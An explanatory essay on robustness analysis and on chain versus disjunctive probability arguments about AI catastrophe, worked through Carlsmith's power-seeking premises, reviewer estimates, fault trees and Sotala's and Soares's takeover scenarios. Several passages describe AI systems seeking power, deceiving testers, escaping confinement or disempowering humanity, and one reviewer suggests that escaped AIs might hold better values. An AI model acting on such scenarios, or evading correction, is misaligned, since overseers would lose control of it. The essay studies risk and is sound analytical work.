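# Robustness analysis and disjunctive reasoning about future AI

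## What it means for a conclusion about future AI to survive a change of assumptions

Robustness analysis is the search for conclusions that hold under different assumptions, and for the assumptions on which those conclusions depend. Biologists and climate scientists use it on models that they cannot fully test. It matters a good deal in the study of artificial intelligence (AI) because so much of the debate concerns machines that nobody has built, such as a system that could run a large company without human help. Disjunctive reasoning is one way to look for robust conclusions. The conclusion of a disjunctive argument follows if any one of several routes happens, so it can stand even if some of the routes prove impossible, whereas a conjunctive argument requires every step to happen.

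### Why nobody can check the premises directly

An argument about future AI needs premises about what the systems will be able to do, what goals they will pursue and how soon they will arrive. Present systems offer some evidence on all three questions but do not settle them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, found solid empirical evidence for some dangers, including harms from AI-generated media. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, it had to rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. It judged that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

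Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have not been shown to be reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of methods for predicting AGI, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The review points out that no forecaster had a track record on AGI when it was written, in early 2026, because AGI had not arrived. Accuracy on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI. The review also cites an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had already failed.

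Some decisions about AI must be made before the premises can be checked, which is why people look for conclusions that hold whichever premises turn out to be true.

### Assumption sets, parameters and structure

An *assumption set* is a complete choice of the premises, numbers and model form used to draw a conclusion. A *robust conclusion* stays the same across a stated range of assumption sets, and is robust only relative to that range. Pearl (2012), in *Robustness of Causal Claims*, calls a claim robust when it is insensitive to violations of *some* of the assumptions behind it. Such a claim may still fail if a different assumption is false.

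Philosophers of science also use "robustness" for a related idea. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) defines robust results, as a first pass, as those on which varied derivations, tests or lines of evidence converge. According to *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022), the biologist Richard Levins proposed looking for such results when models lack a background theory with exact solutions.

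A model's assumptions are either *parameters*, which are numbers in the model, or *structural assumptions*, which are choices about its form. For example, some forecasts track the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. According to Sarma and colleagues, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth later. If a system can manage one-hour tasks, its successors will need about 5.3 doublings to manage a 40-hour working week. That takes 37 months if the length doubles every seven months, and 21 months if it doubles every four. The doubling time is a parameter, but the assumption that the length keeps doubling at a steady rate is structural, and no choice of doubling time can represent a curve that flattens out at 20 hours.

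Some conclusions hold for every value of the parameters. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) describes properties that hold structurally, meaning for a whole family of systems, purely because of their shared form. Without such a guarantee, an analyst can check whether a property holds within stated bounds on the parameters, and can measure its robustness by the size of the region where it holds. For example, under steady doubling, the successors eventually reach 40-hour tasks whatever the doubling time. The conclusion that they do so within three years is weaker, because it holds only for doubling times below about 6.8 months. Even the first conclusion is guaranteed only for curves that keep doubling.

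### A number, a ranking and a decision

People often call an analysis robust without saying which of its outputs are robust. Suppose a government must decide whether to order an expensive safety test before a company releases a new AI system. Officials estimate the probability that the first serious accident will come from misuse and the probability that it will come from malfunction. Only one accident can be the first, so they can add the two probabilities. They will order the test if the total exceeds, say, 5%.

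| Assumption set | Misuse | Malfunction | Total | Order the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 3.5% | 2.0% | 5.5% | Yes |
| Much faster progress | 20% | 10% | 30% | Yes |
| Better security, less reliable systems | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.5% | Yes |
| Slightly fewer skilled attackers | 2.9% | 2.0% | 4.9% | No |

Faster progress multiplies the total more than fivefold, but misuse remains the larger danger and the officials still order the test. Better security combined with less reliable systems leaves the total unchanged but reverses the ranking of the two dangers. The tiny change in the last row preserves the ranking and shifts the total by just over half a percentage point, but it reverses the decision because the starting estimate was close to the decision threshold. Showing that the total, the ranking or the decision is robust therefore doesn't show that the other two are.

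The 5% threshold is also an assumption, and it depends more on values than on facts. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers who accept the same forecasts may still choose differently because they weigh harms and benefits differently.

All four rows also share the structural assumption that the danger takes the form of a distinct accident. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an overt AI takeover causes catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Even with carefully varied percentages, the table would be of little use to an official who expects gradual erosion.

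In real forecasts, too, some outputs are more robust than others. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060; in a similar 2023 survey, it was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Both dates moved earlier, and Sarma and colleagues call this direction robust. The dates themselves are less robust. The two medians in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, although the questions are related, so anyone who needs a date has to settle the definition first.

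Researchers who re-analyse published science have begun to grade these differences. The automated procedure in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) changes one analytical choice, such as the statistical model, keeps the rest of the analysis fixed, and scores the effect from 1 to 9. The lowest scores mean that the numbers change but the interpretation does not. Middle scores mean that the findings need some qualification or that secondary findings change, and the highest mean that a principal conclusion needs major qualification, loses its support or reverses. The scale would suit arguments about AI quite well, but changing one choice at a time cannot reveal a reversal that requires two changes together.

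### Probabilities for steps and for alternatives

The probability of B *given* A, or conditional probability, is the probability that B happens in those cases where A happens. To find the probability that several things all happen, one multiplies conditional probabilities by the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Let A be the claim that some laboratory builds a system able to run a large company without human help, B the claim that a company puts such a system in charge, and C the claim that the system then does serious damage its owners did not intend. Suppose P(A) is 0.5, P(B given A) is 0.4, and P(C given A and B) is 0.1. The probability that all three claims are true is the product of these numbers, 0.02. Of 1,000 equally likely futures, 500 contain the system, 200 of those 500 contain a company that puts it in charge, and 20 of those 200 contain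 the damage.

The rule requires each *stage probability*, the probability of one step in a chain, to take the earlier steps as given. The steps need not be independent, so one step can affect the probability of another. In the example, B cannot happen without A, so the plain probability of B is 0.2, and the plain probability of C is 0.02. It is easy to multiply these plain probabilities by mistake, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.002. That is a tenth of the right answer because the calculation counts the early steps more than once.

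For alternatives the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that criminals steal a powerful model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), a 0.2 probability that a foreign government steals them, and a 0.1 probability that both do. The probability of at least one theft is then 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4. We subtract 0.1 because adding 0.3 and 0.2 double-counts the cases in which both thefts happen.

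The overlap, which is the probability that both thefts succeed, depends on how the two are connected. If the thefts exclude each other, the overlap is zero and the probability of at least one theft is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If they are independent, the overlap is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the probability is 0.44. But the thefts may have a *common cause*, one underlying fact that makes both more likely, such as careless security at the laboratory. In the extreme case, the government succeeds only if the criminals also succeed, so the overlap is 0.2 and the probability falls to 0.3. In all of these cases, the criminals' chance of success is 0.3 and the government's is 0.2.

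Another way to handle overlap is to count each alternative only when the earlier ones fail, which helps as the list of alternatives grows. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue. A second boat adds nothing once the first company has sent one, so the relevant probability is that the second company sends a boat *if the first does not*. In the theft example, criminals succeed in 300 of 1,000 futures and the government succeeds in 100 of the remaining 700, so the total is again 400.

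*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that a disaster that needs several conditions together can be no more probable than any one of them, and that a disaster that any of several conditions would cause is at least as probable as each. The post's conjunctive example is Joseph Carlsmith's argument, which gives six necessary conditions for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Its disjunctive example is Nate Soares's model, in which any of several conditions can cause catastrophe. The post also warns that both forms simplify, since a real disaster might follow from conditions A and B together, or from C alone.

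### The same event in either form

"Not all of these happen" means the same as "at least one of these fails to happen". This equivalence is one of De Morgan's laws, and it lets us turn a chain of steps into a list of alternatives. In the example of the company run by AI, the damage requires all three steps. It does not occur if nobody builds the system (0.5), if somebody builds it but no company hands over control (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), or if a company hands over control but the damage does not follow (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). These probabilities add up to 0.98, which is 1 minus the 0.02 probability of damage calculated from the chain.

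The translation also works in the other direction. "At least one theft occurs" is the denial of "the criminals fail and the government fails". The criminals fail in 700 futures out of 1,000, and the government also fails in 600 of those, so a theft occurs in the same 400 futures.

Cappelen and colleagues base their analysis on this equivalence. They list four ways humanity might survive advanced AI: science never produces extremely powerful systems; humanity bans the research; the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity; or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one of these is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have failed gets a probability of destruction of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561. Adding the probabilities that each is the first to succeed gives a probability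 of survival of 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 = 0.3439, which equals 1 − 0.6561.

The form of an argument therefore cannot change a *coherent* probability, one that obeys the rules of probability and so gives equivalent descriptions the same value. But it may well change people's judgements. Cappelen and colleagues favour their list of survival routes partly because it places the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of finding flaws in an account of its destruction. This helps in debate and may bring neglected assumptions to light, but it is not evidence about AI. A reader who puts the probability of destruction at 2% after hearing a chain of steps, and at 10% after going through the safeguards, has two estimates that cannot both be right and must work out which to revise.

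Comparing two forecasts can mislead because the ratio between them depends on whether we use the probability of survival or of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues compare their pessimist with a strong optimist who gives each safeguard a 90% chance of working, and they write that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times more probable. That is the ratio for destruction, which the pessimist puts at 0.6561 and the optimist at 0.0001. The optimist puts survival at 0.9999 and the pessimist at 0.3439, a ratio of about 2.9.

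Some disputes between the conjunctive and disjunctive forms are about substance as well as wording. The discussants in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* wanted to balance a pessimistic view on which survival is conjunctive, meaning that many things must go right, against an optimistic view on which it is disjunctive, meaning that any of several things would suffice. Balancing them makes sense because they rest on different structural assumptions rather than describing one model in two ways.

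### Four questions for a claim of robustness

To help test any claim that a conclusion is robust, a reader can ask what the analyst varied, over what range, which conclusion stayed fixed, and what the analyst never varied.

Cappelen and colleagues hold that the probability of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%", on any reasonably moderate view. They vary the chance that each of four safeguards works, from 5% to 90% across five imaginary people. A sixth, a "hesitant pessimist", gives each safeguard a chance between 5% and 25%, which implies a probability of destruction between 32% and 81%. The preprint gives the lower figure as roughly 24%, which is an arithmetic error.

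The estimate ranges from 0.01% to about 66% across the five positions, but the claim that it exceeds 5% holds for all except the strong optimist. The paper sets the strong optimist aside because of the difficulties it raises for each safeguard, so the robustness of its conclusion depends on those arguments as well as the calculation. The margin is also small in some cases. If all four safeguards have the same chance of working, the estimate stays above 5% only while that chance is below about 53%. The "moderate optimist" gives each safeguard a 50% chance, which produces an estimate of 6.25%.

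Every calculation uses four safeguards, although the paper acknowledges that one could add "other survival stories". Adding a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed would cut the moderate optimist's figure to about 3.1%, below the 5% line, without changing the original four estimates.

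## Writing a risk argument as a chain of necessary steps

One extra safeguard on a list of four was enough to move an estimate across a 5% line, so the choice of steps in a conjunctive argument deserves as much care as the numbers. The analyst begins with a specific outcome and a date. "AI goes badly" is too vague, because two people can agree on its probability while picturing quite different events. The analyst then lists the steps that the outcome needs, and tests each one by trying to tell a believable story in which the outcome happens without it. If that is easy, the step is optional and doesn't belong in the chain as it stands.

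The steps then need an order. A coherent person gets the same product from any order, but it is usually easiest to follow time, since one can imagine standing at each point with the earlier steps already past. The analyst then multiplies the stage probabilities by the chain rule. The product is the probability that the outcome arrives by way of every listed step, which may be less than the probability that it arrives at all:

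P(outcome) = P(every step happens and the outcome follows) + P(the outcome happens although some step fails)

The last term is easy to forget. It is zero only if every step on the list is necessary, and few lists about future technology meet that condition.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The chain ends in an existential catastrophe (roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070, caused by AI systems that seek power over people in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith chose 2070 because many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were right.

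He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand reasonably well how gaining power would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system is *misaligned* here if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in unintended ways. The last column of the table follows 1,000 equally likely futures through the chain.

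| Step | What has to happen by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Futures remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 650 |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 520 |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe APS systems prove much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 208 |
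| High-impact failure | Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
| Catastrophe | That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%.

He gives reasons for each figure, and critics can attack them separately. The 20% he reserves for weak incentives comes mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the work instead. On alignment difficulty, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But the step compares how hard it is to build safe systems and misaligned ones that people would still want to use, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many of the misaligned ones unless they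 actively deceived their testers. On disempowerment, he points out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control.

The chain also shows where Carlsmith's optimism comes from. Of the 949 futures that avoid this catastrophe, 350 do so because APS systems are not feasible by 2070 and 312 because alignment turns out not to be so difficult. People contain the damage after a trillion-dollar failure in only about 81. Feasibility and alignment difficulty are therefore probably the best places to start for anyone hoping to change his estimate.

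He treated the numbers as rough. Multiplying his low figures for the premises gave about 1%, and multiplying his high figures gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

### What the product leaves out

Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe before 2070 without all six premises being true. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A developer might accidentally release a misaligned system that nobody found attractive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, bringing the total to 6% or 7%, and he admits that the size of this addition is especially unprincipled.

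The 5% figure is a lower bound only in the sense that the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. If Carlsmith overestimated several stage probabilities, their product could well be higher than the true total.

In an exchange with critics, he explained why he kept the addition small. He argued that feasibility is a fairly undemanding premise, and that almost any catastrophe of this kind would involve a high-impact failure, disempowerment and a catastrophic result. Incentives and alignment difficulty are therefore the steps most likely to fail in a world where the catastrophe happens anyway. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk. That limit is generous, since it would allow a total of about 10%, well above the total his own addition gives. The argument is persuasive for the later steps, which are nearly part of the outcome's definition, but weaker for incentives,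 because the story about curiosity is rather easy to imagine.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, accepted Carlsmith's figures for feasibility and catastrophe but gave 90% to incentives, 75% to alignment difficulty, 90% to high-impact failure and 80% to disempowerment. His six figures multiply to 30%. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way at 35% to 40%, so between a seventh and a quarter of his total lies outside the chain. Part of this gap arises because Lifland's wider figure also includes outcomes such as people using obedient AI systems to do terrible things, whereas Carlsmith's extra points cover only power-seeking AI.

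*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, puts an even larger share of the risk outside loss of control. It estimates that if AGI arrives by 2070, the probability of existential catastrophe is 6% from loss of control and 12% from all AGI-related causes combined. Because these figures assume AGI arrives, they should be compared with the product of Carlsmith's steps after feasibility, which is 5.1% divided by 65%, or 7.9%. The two loss-of-control estimates are fairly close, although AGI and APS systems are not quite the same. But by the contest entry's estimates, a government that prepared only for loss of control would be preparing for half of the risk.

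### Where the reviewers disagree

Twelve reviewers commented on Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities, nine of them for every step. The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so wide a range that an average would be of very little use.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated overall |
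|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
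| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The four reviewers with the highest overall estimates and the five with the lowest gave similar answers on incentives, with medians of 78% and 80%. They differed only a little on feasibility, with medians of 70% and 55%. The gaps are much larger in the middle of the chain, where the medians are 73% and 40% for alignment difficulty, 85% and 40% for high-impact failure, and 72% and 30% for disempowerment. The reviewers disagreed much more about whether people could keep such systems under control than about whether the systems would exist, though nine invited reviewers are not a representative sample.

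Reviewers reached low totals for different reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel both expected APS systems to take longer. Aschenbrenner also gave the final step only 50%, because he thought AI systems that escaped correction might have values only subtly different from ours, or even better ones. The anonymous reviewer was more confident than Carlsmith about feasibility and alignment difficulty, but reached a total of 2%, almost entirely because they gave high-impact failure only 10%.

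Dividing one person's estimate for each step by another's shows where they disagree and by how much. Lifland's product is 5.8 times Carlsmith's, and that ratio is the product of the ratios for the separate steps: 1 for feasibility, 1.1 for incentives, 1.9 for alignment difficulty, 1.4 for high-impact failure, 2 for disempowerment and 1 for catastrophe. The two disagree mostly about alignment difficulty and disempowerment, not about the date of arrival. Two steps also account for nearly all of the gap between Carlsmith and the philosopher David Thorstad. If we replace Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment with Carlsmith's 40% and 40%, his estimate rises about 32,000-fold, to 0.7%.

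Readers may also want to multiply the figures themselves, since the reviewers were free to give an overall probability that differed from the product. Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. He doubted that multiplying stages was a sound method, and he thought that one should defer somewhat to pessimists. Anyone disputing his 65% must therefore address those views as well as his six figures.

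### Updating the chain as events unfold

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He explained in a 2023 essay that 5% had been too low. With feasibility at 65%, a total of 5% implied that humanity would have about a 92% chance of avoiding this catastrophe once APS systems existed. He did not expect to feel that safe when facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. You can check any chain the same way, by imagining that the early steps have come true and seeing whether you would then accept the remaining probability.

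Carlsmith did not publish new figures for the six premises with this revision, so readers can't tell which of them changed. But greater confidence in feasibility cannot explain the whole change, because even certainty about that step would raise the original product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later step or about scenarios outside the chain.

In November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no date or premises for that estimate, so it is not a repeat of the 2021 calculation.

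When a step has definitely happened, its probability becomes 1 and it drops out of the product. With Carlsmith's original figures, removing feasibility gives an overall probability of 7.9%, then removing incentives gives 9.9%, and removing alignment difficulty gives 24.7%. After a high-impact failure, it would be 38%.

Someone can expect to become more worried later without being more worried now. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. But there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero, so the average of the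 two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 8%.

Because the possible rises and falls in a probability must balance on average, a person should see at most a one-in-*x* chance that theirs will one day be *x* times higher. A well-made chain obeys this rule automatically. Carlsmith's figures give the first three steps a 20.8% chance of all happening, and if they do, his estimate becomes 4.8 times higher, the most the rule allows. By the same rule, he should have thought in 2021 that his estimate was less than 50% likely to more than double. When it did so soon afterwards, he allowed that new evidence might explain part of the change but suspected that he had simply been wrong.

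By 2026 the evidence on feasibility is considerable. The length of task that AI agents can complete on their own has doubled repeatedly since 2019. But completing long tasks is more direct evidence of planning than of an understanding of power, and an APS system needs both. On incentives, Carlsmith observed in 2025 that companies were already aiming to build superintelligence, under strong commercial and geopolitical pressure. A reader who treats both steps as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets 9.9%.

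Keeping the other figures is often a mistake, because each stage's probability is an average over the different times and ways the earlier steps could happen. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty partly reflects the fifty years researchers might have to work on the problem. Suppose he would have said 55% if APS systems arrived early and 35% if they arrived late, and thought a quarter of the feasible cases would be early. The weighted average is 40%. If he learned that the systems had come early, he should use 55%, and his estimate with both feasibility and incentives granted would be 13.6% instead of 9.9%.

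Some events affect the probability of several steps at once. In 2026 AI developers lost control of their systems in a number of incidents, and laboratories and officials began considering changes to how AI is developed. Nothing so far has caused close to $1 trillion of damage, so the high-impact failure has not happened. The incidents make it more likely that alignment is difficult. Their effect on high-impact failure depends on how people respond, because one of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting that step was that smaller failures would come first and people would respond to them. The step becomes less likely than he thought if the response is thorough, and more likely if the incidents keep getting worse while companies carry on as before.

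### Telling a good split from a bad one

Splitting a forecast into well-chosen steps lets people check one part without settling the rest. An economist can judge whether narrow systems would serve most businesses without a view on how machines acquire goals. This only works if everyone understands the steps the same way. Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too loosely worded for a betting market, and that two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. For example, one anonymous reviewer put the probability that permanent human disempowerment would be a catastrophe at far below 0.1%, which may reflect a startling moral view or a misreading of the premise.

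Including unnecessary steps in a chain makes its product understate the total risk. In Carlsmith's chain, the step about incentives is the most likely to be unnecessary. In an appendix, he rewrote the argument without it, as three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, which he also rounds to 5%. It should be at least as high as the original 5.1%, because every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three. The half-point shortfall is tiny compared with his other uncertainties, but in a chain with larger probabilities the same comparison could reveal a serious inconsistency.

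Overlapping steps distort the final estimate when people judge them as if they were separate. Suppose an editor adds the step "somebody puts a misaligned system into use" just before high-impact failure and gives it a probability of 70%. High-impact failure already required such a system to be in use, and Carlsmith's 65% already allowed for the chance that none would be. The new step is harmless if the editor raises the probability of high-impact failure to 93%, since 0.70 × 0.93 is about 0.65. If the editor leaves it at 65%, the final estimate drops from 5.1% to 3.6% without any new evidence about AI.

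Forgetting to condition on the earlier steps can cause a much larger error. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment assumes that the earlier steps have happened. His unconditional probability of disempowerment through these steps was 5.4%, and a reader who used that in place of the 40% would get a final answer of 0.7%. The mistake is hard to spot in a finished table because 5.4% looks like a sensible probability for the end of human control. Writing out the earlier steps in full beside each question helps.

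The wording should also make clear how many chances a step has to come true. Lifland worried that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular system is to disempower humanity, when safety requires that no developer anywhere releases such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of releasing one, the probability that at least one would is 65%. The chances would not be independent, because developers copy each other's methods and share some regulators, but a reader who pictured a single careful laboratory would still give too low a figure.

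Using fewer steps avoids some of these errors but hides others. Critics argue that long chains push estimates down, partly because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Carlsmith accepts that danger but replies that people who estimate the conclusion directly can overlook how many things have to happen first. Writing a long and a short version of the argument, and explaining any difference between their estimates, guards against both mistakes better than either version alone.

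## Writing a risk argument as a set of alternative routes

Carlsmith's chain describes one kind of catastrophe, and Lifland thought that part of the danger lay outside it. To cover more of it, an analyst can list several routes, each of which would be enough to bring about the outcome. The outcome and the date need to be as specific as they are for a chain. The analyst estimates the probability of each route by writing out its steps and multiplying their probabilities. The analyst also has to estimate how likely two or more routes are to happen together, which a single chain doesn't require, and the combined probability depends heavily on that estimate.

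Suppose there are five routes and each has a 10% chance of happening.

| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 50% |
| They are independent | 41% |
| All five need a condition that has a 25% chance of holding, and each then has an independent 40% chance | 23% |
| They always happen together | 10% |

In the second row, the chance that none of the five routes happens is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one happens is 41%. In the third row, all five routes depend on a shared condition that has a 25% chance of holding. If it holds, the chance that at least one route happens is 92%, so the overall chance is 92% of 25%, or 23%.

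The analyst can again estimate the probability of each route given that the earlier ones fail. In the third row, that gives 10% for the first route, 6.7% for the second and 1.7% for the fifth, because each failure is evidence that the shared condition doesn't hold. An analyst who writes 10% every time has assumed that the routes are independent, perhaps without noticing.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe one plausible common cause of failure, which is that essential institutions may fail together if they all depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. Blocking one route reduces the danger from that route, but they would examine the alternatives and shared vulnerabilities before saying anything about the total danger. They offer no probabilities of their own.

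### Fault trees

Engineers draw arguments of this kind as a *fault tree*. The accident stands at the top, its possible causes stand below, and gates connect them. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event below it happens. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one does. A chain such as Carlsmith's is a single AND gate, and a list of routes is an OR gate with an AND gate under each branch. (Psychologists have used the same diagrams to study how well people notice missing branches.)

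The analyst uses the chain rule at an AND gate. At an OR gate with independent inputs, they multiply the chances that each input does not happen and subtract the result from 1. In the mixed case from *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* (A and B together, or C alone), suppose A has a 50% chance, B has a 20% chance given A, and C has a 5% chance. The AND gate gives 10%, and the OR gate gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%.

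If two branches depend on the same event, they are not independent, and the OR rule can give the wrong probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that thieves steal a powerful model's weights, and that a theft makes possible both a cyberattack and a biological attack, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each route then has a 10% chance, and the OR rule gives 19%. The correct figure is 15%, because both attacks require a theft, and at least one attack succeeds in 75% of the cases where a theft occurs. The analyst can get this figure by redrawing the tree so that the theft appears only once, joined by an AND gate to "at least one attack succeeds".

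### Sotala's alternatives

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* summarises Kaj Sotala's book chapter on the ways AGI could cause a catastrophe. Sotala observes that most discussion had followed one story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Concentrating on that story makes people overlook others, and it invites the fair criticism that many of the story's specific details could be wrong. Sotala therefore breaks the story into questions and lists several possible answers to each.

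| Question | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| How large an advantage does the AI gain? | Decisive, enough for complete world domination; or major, enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths |
| How capable is it when it turns against people? | Anything from very low to very high |
| What makes it dangerous? | Rapid growth in the abilities of one system or a group; a few crucial skills, such as cyberwarfare; a gradual shift of power to AI |
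| How does it come to act freely? | It escapes; people release it; or it stays confined but people always follow its advice |
| How many AIs are involved? | One or several |

Different answers produce very different scenarios. In one, companies and governments hand over functions to AI systems because they benefit from doing so, until the systems make all the decisions. In another, many weak, misaligned prototypes act against people despite poor odds of success, because waiting would let a rival system move first. Society contains them only after they cause catastrophic damage.

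The analysis is most useful against objections to superintelligence. An AI that was good enough at biological warfare or social manipulation could be dangerous without surpassing people at everything else, so a proof that superintelligence is impossible would rule out only some of the routes. The level of skill required depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI.

The number of routes can be misleading. At its finest divisions, Sotala's summary table lists nine sources of capability, nine ways to gain autonomy, two levels of advantage and two answers about the number of AIs, which makes 324 combinations, not counting the options for when the AI turns against people. But every combination needs both some source of dangerous capability and some way for the AI to act freely. In fault-tree terms, the table is an AND gate with OR gates beneath it. If the first requirement had a 30% chance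 of being met, and the second a 50% chance given the first, the chance that any of the 324 combinations occurs could not exceed 15%.

The probabilities of the scenarios also cannot simply be added. Sotala (2016) pointed out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that the routes he described to a decisive advantage are not mutually exclusive, since an AI that gained power gradually might then find a way to become far more powerful.

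### The 2011 objection: shared presuppositions

Members of the forum LessWrong argued about this weakness in 2011. People associated with the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, had argued that the danger was disjunctive. A draft paper from that group claimed that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, could happen through many paths. The post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* replied that all the paths rest on the same presuppositions, each of which has further requirements.

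The post's example is a shopper called Mary, who has a reason to buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a coffee machine. But she also needs money, and the shop has to be open. If there is a 60% chance that both conditions hold, more reasons for shopping cannot raise the probability of a purchase above 60%. The post treats AGI and explosive self-improvement as the equivalents of the money and the open shop.

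Two commenters made good replies. One said the dichotomy is false because the two forms are interchangeable. The other said the post had shown only that an intelligence explosion *might* be conjunctive, since it never set out the steps.

The point about a ceiling is correct, but only presuppositions shared by every route set that ceiling. All of Sotala's routes need capable AI. His gradual takeover does not need explosive self-improvement, so a low probability of explosive self-improvement lowers only part of his total. The post is less convincing when it says that defining the terms more precisely would reveal more and more conditions and so make the danger less probable. A fuller description of the supermarket doesn't make it less likely to be open. Extra detail lowers the probability only if it adds a requirement that the original claim did not contain.

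### Soares on what has to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) put the probability of ruin from misaligned AGI above 90% within the lifetimes of people alive at the time. Critics had told him that such confidence required a very particular series of disasters. He replied that most possible futures contain a disaster, and that *avoiding* one requires a very particular series of events.

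He sorts the requirements for survival into three groups, and failure in any one group means ruin. First, circumstances must allow someone to use AI to make the world safe. A workable plan has to exist, a leading organisation has to accept it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. Second, researchers have to solve alignment well enough, which requires spotting every lethal problem early and doing much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Third, the organisation that gets there first must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without leaking the technology.

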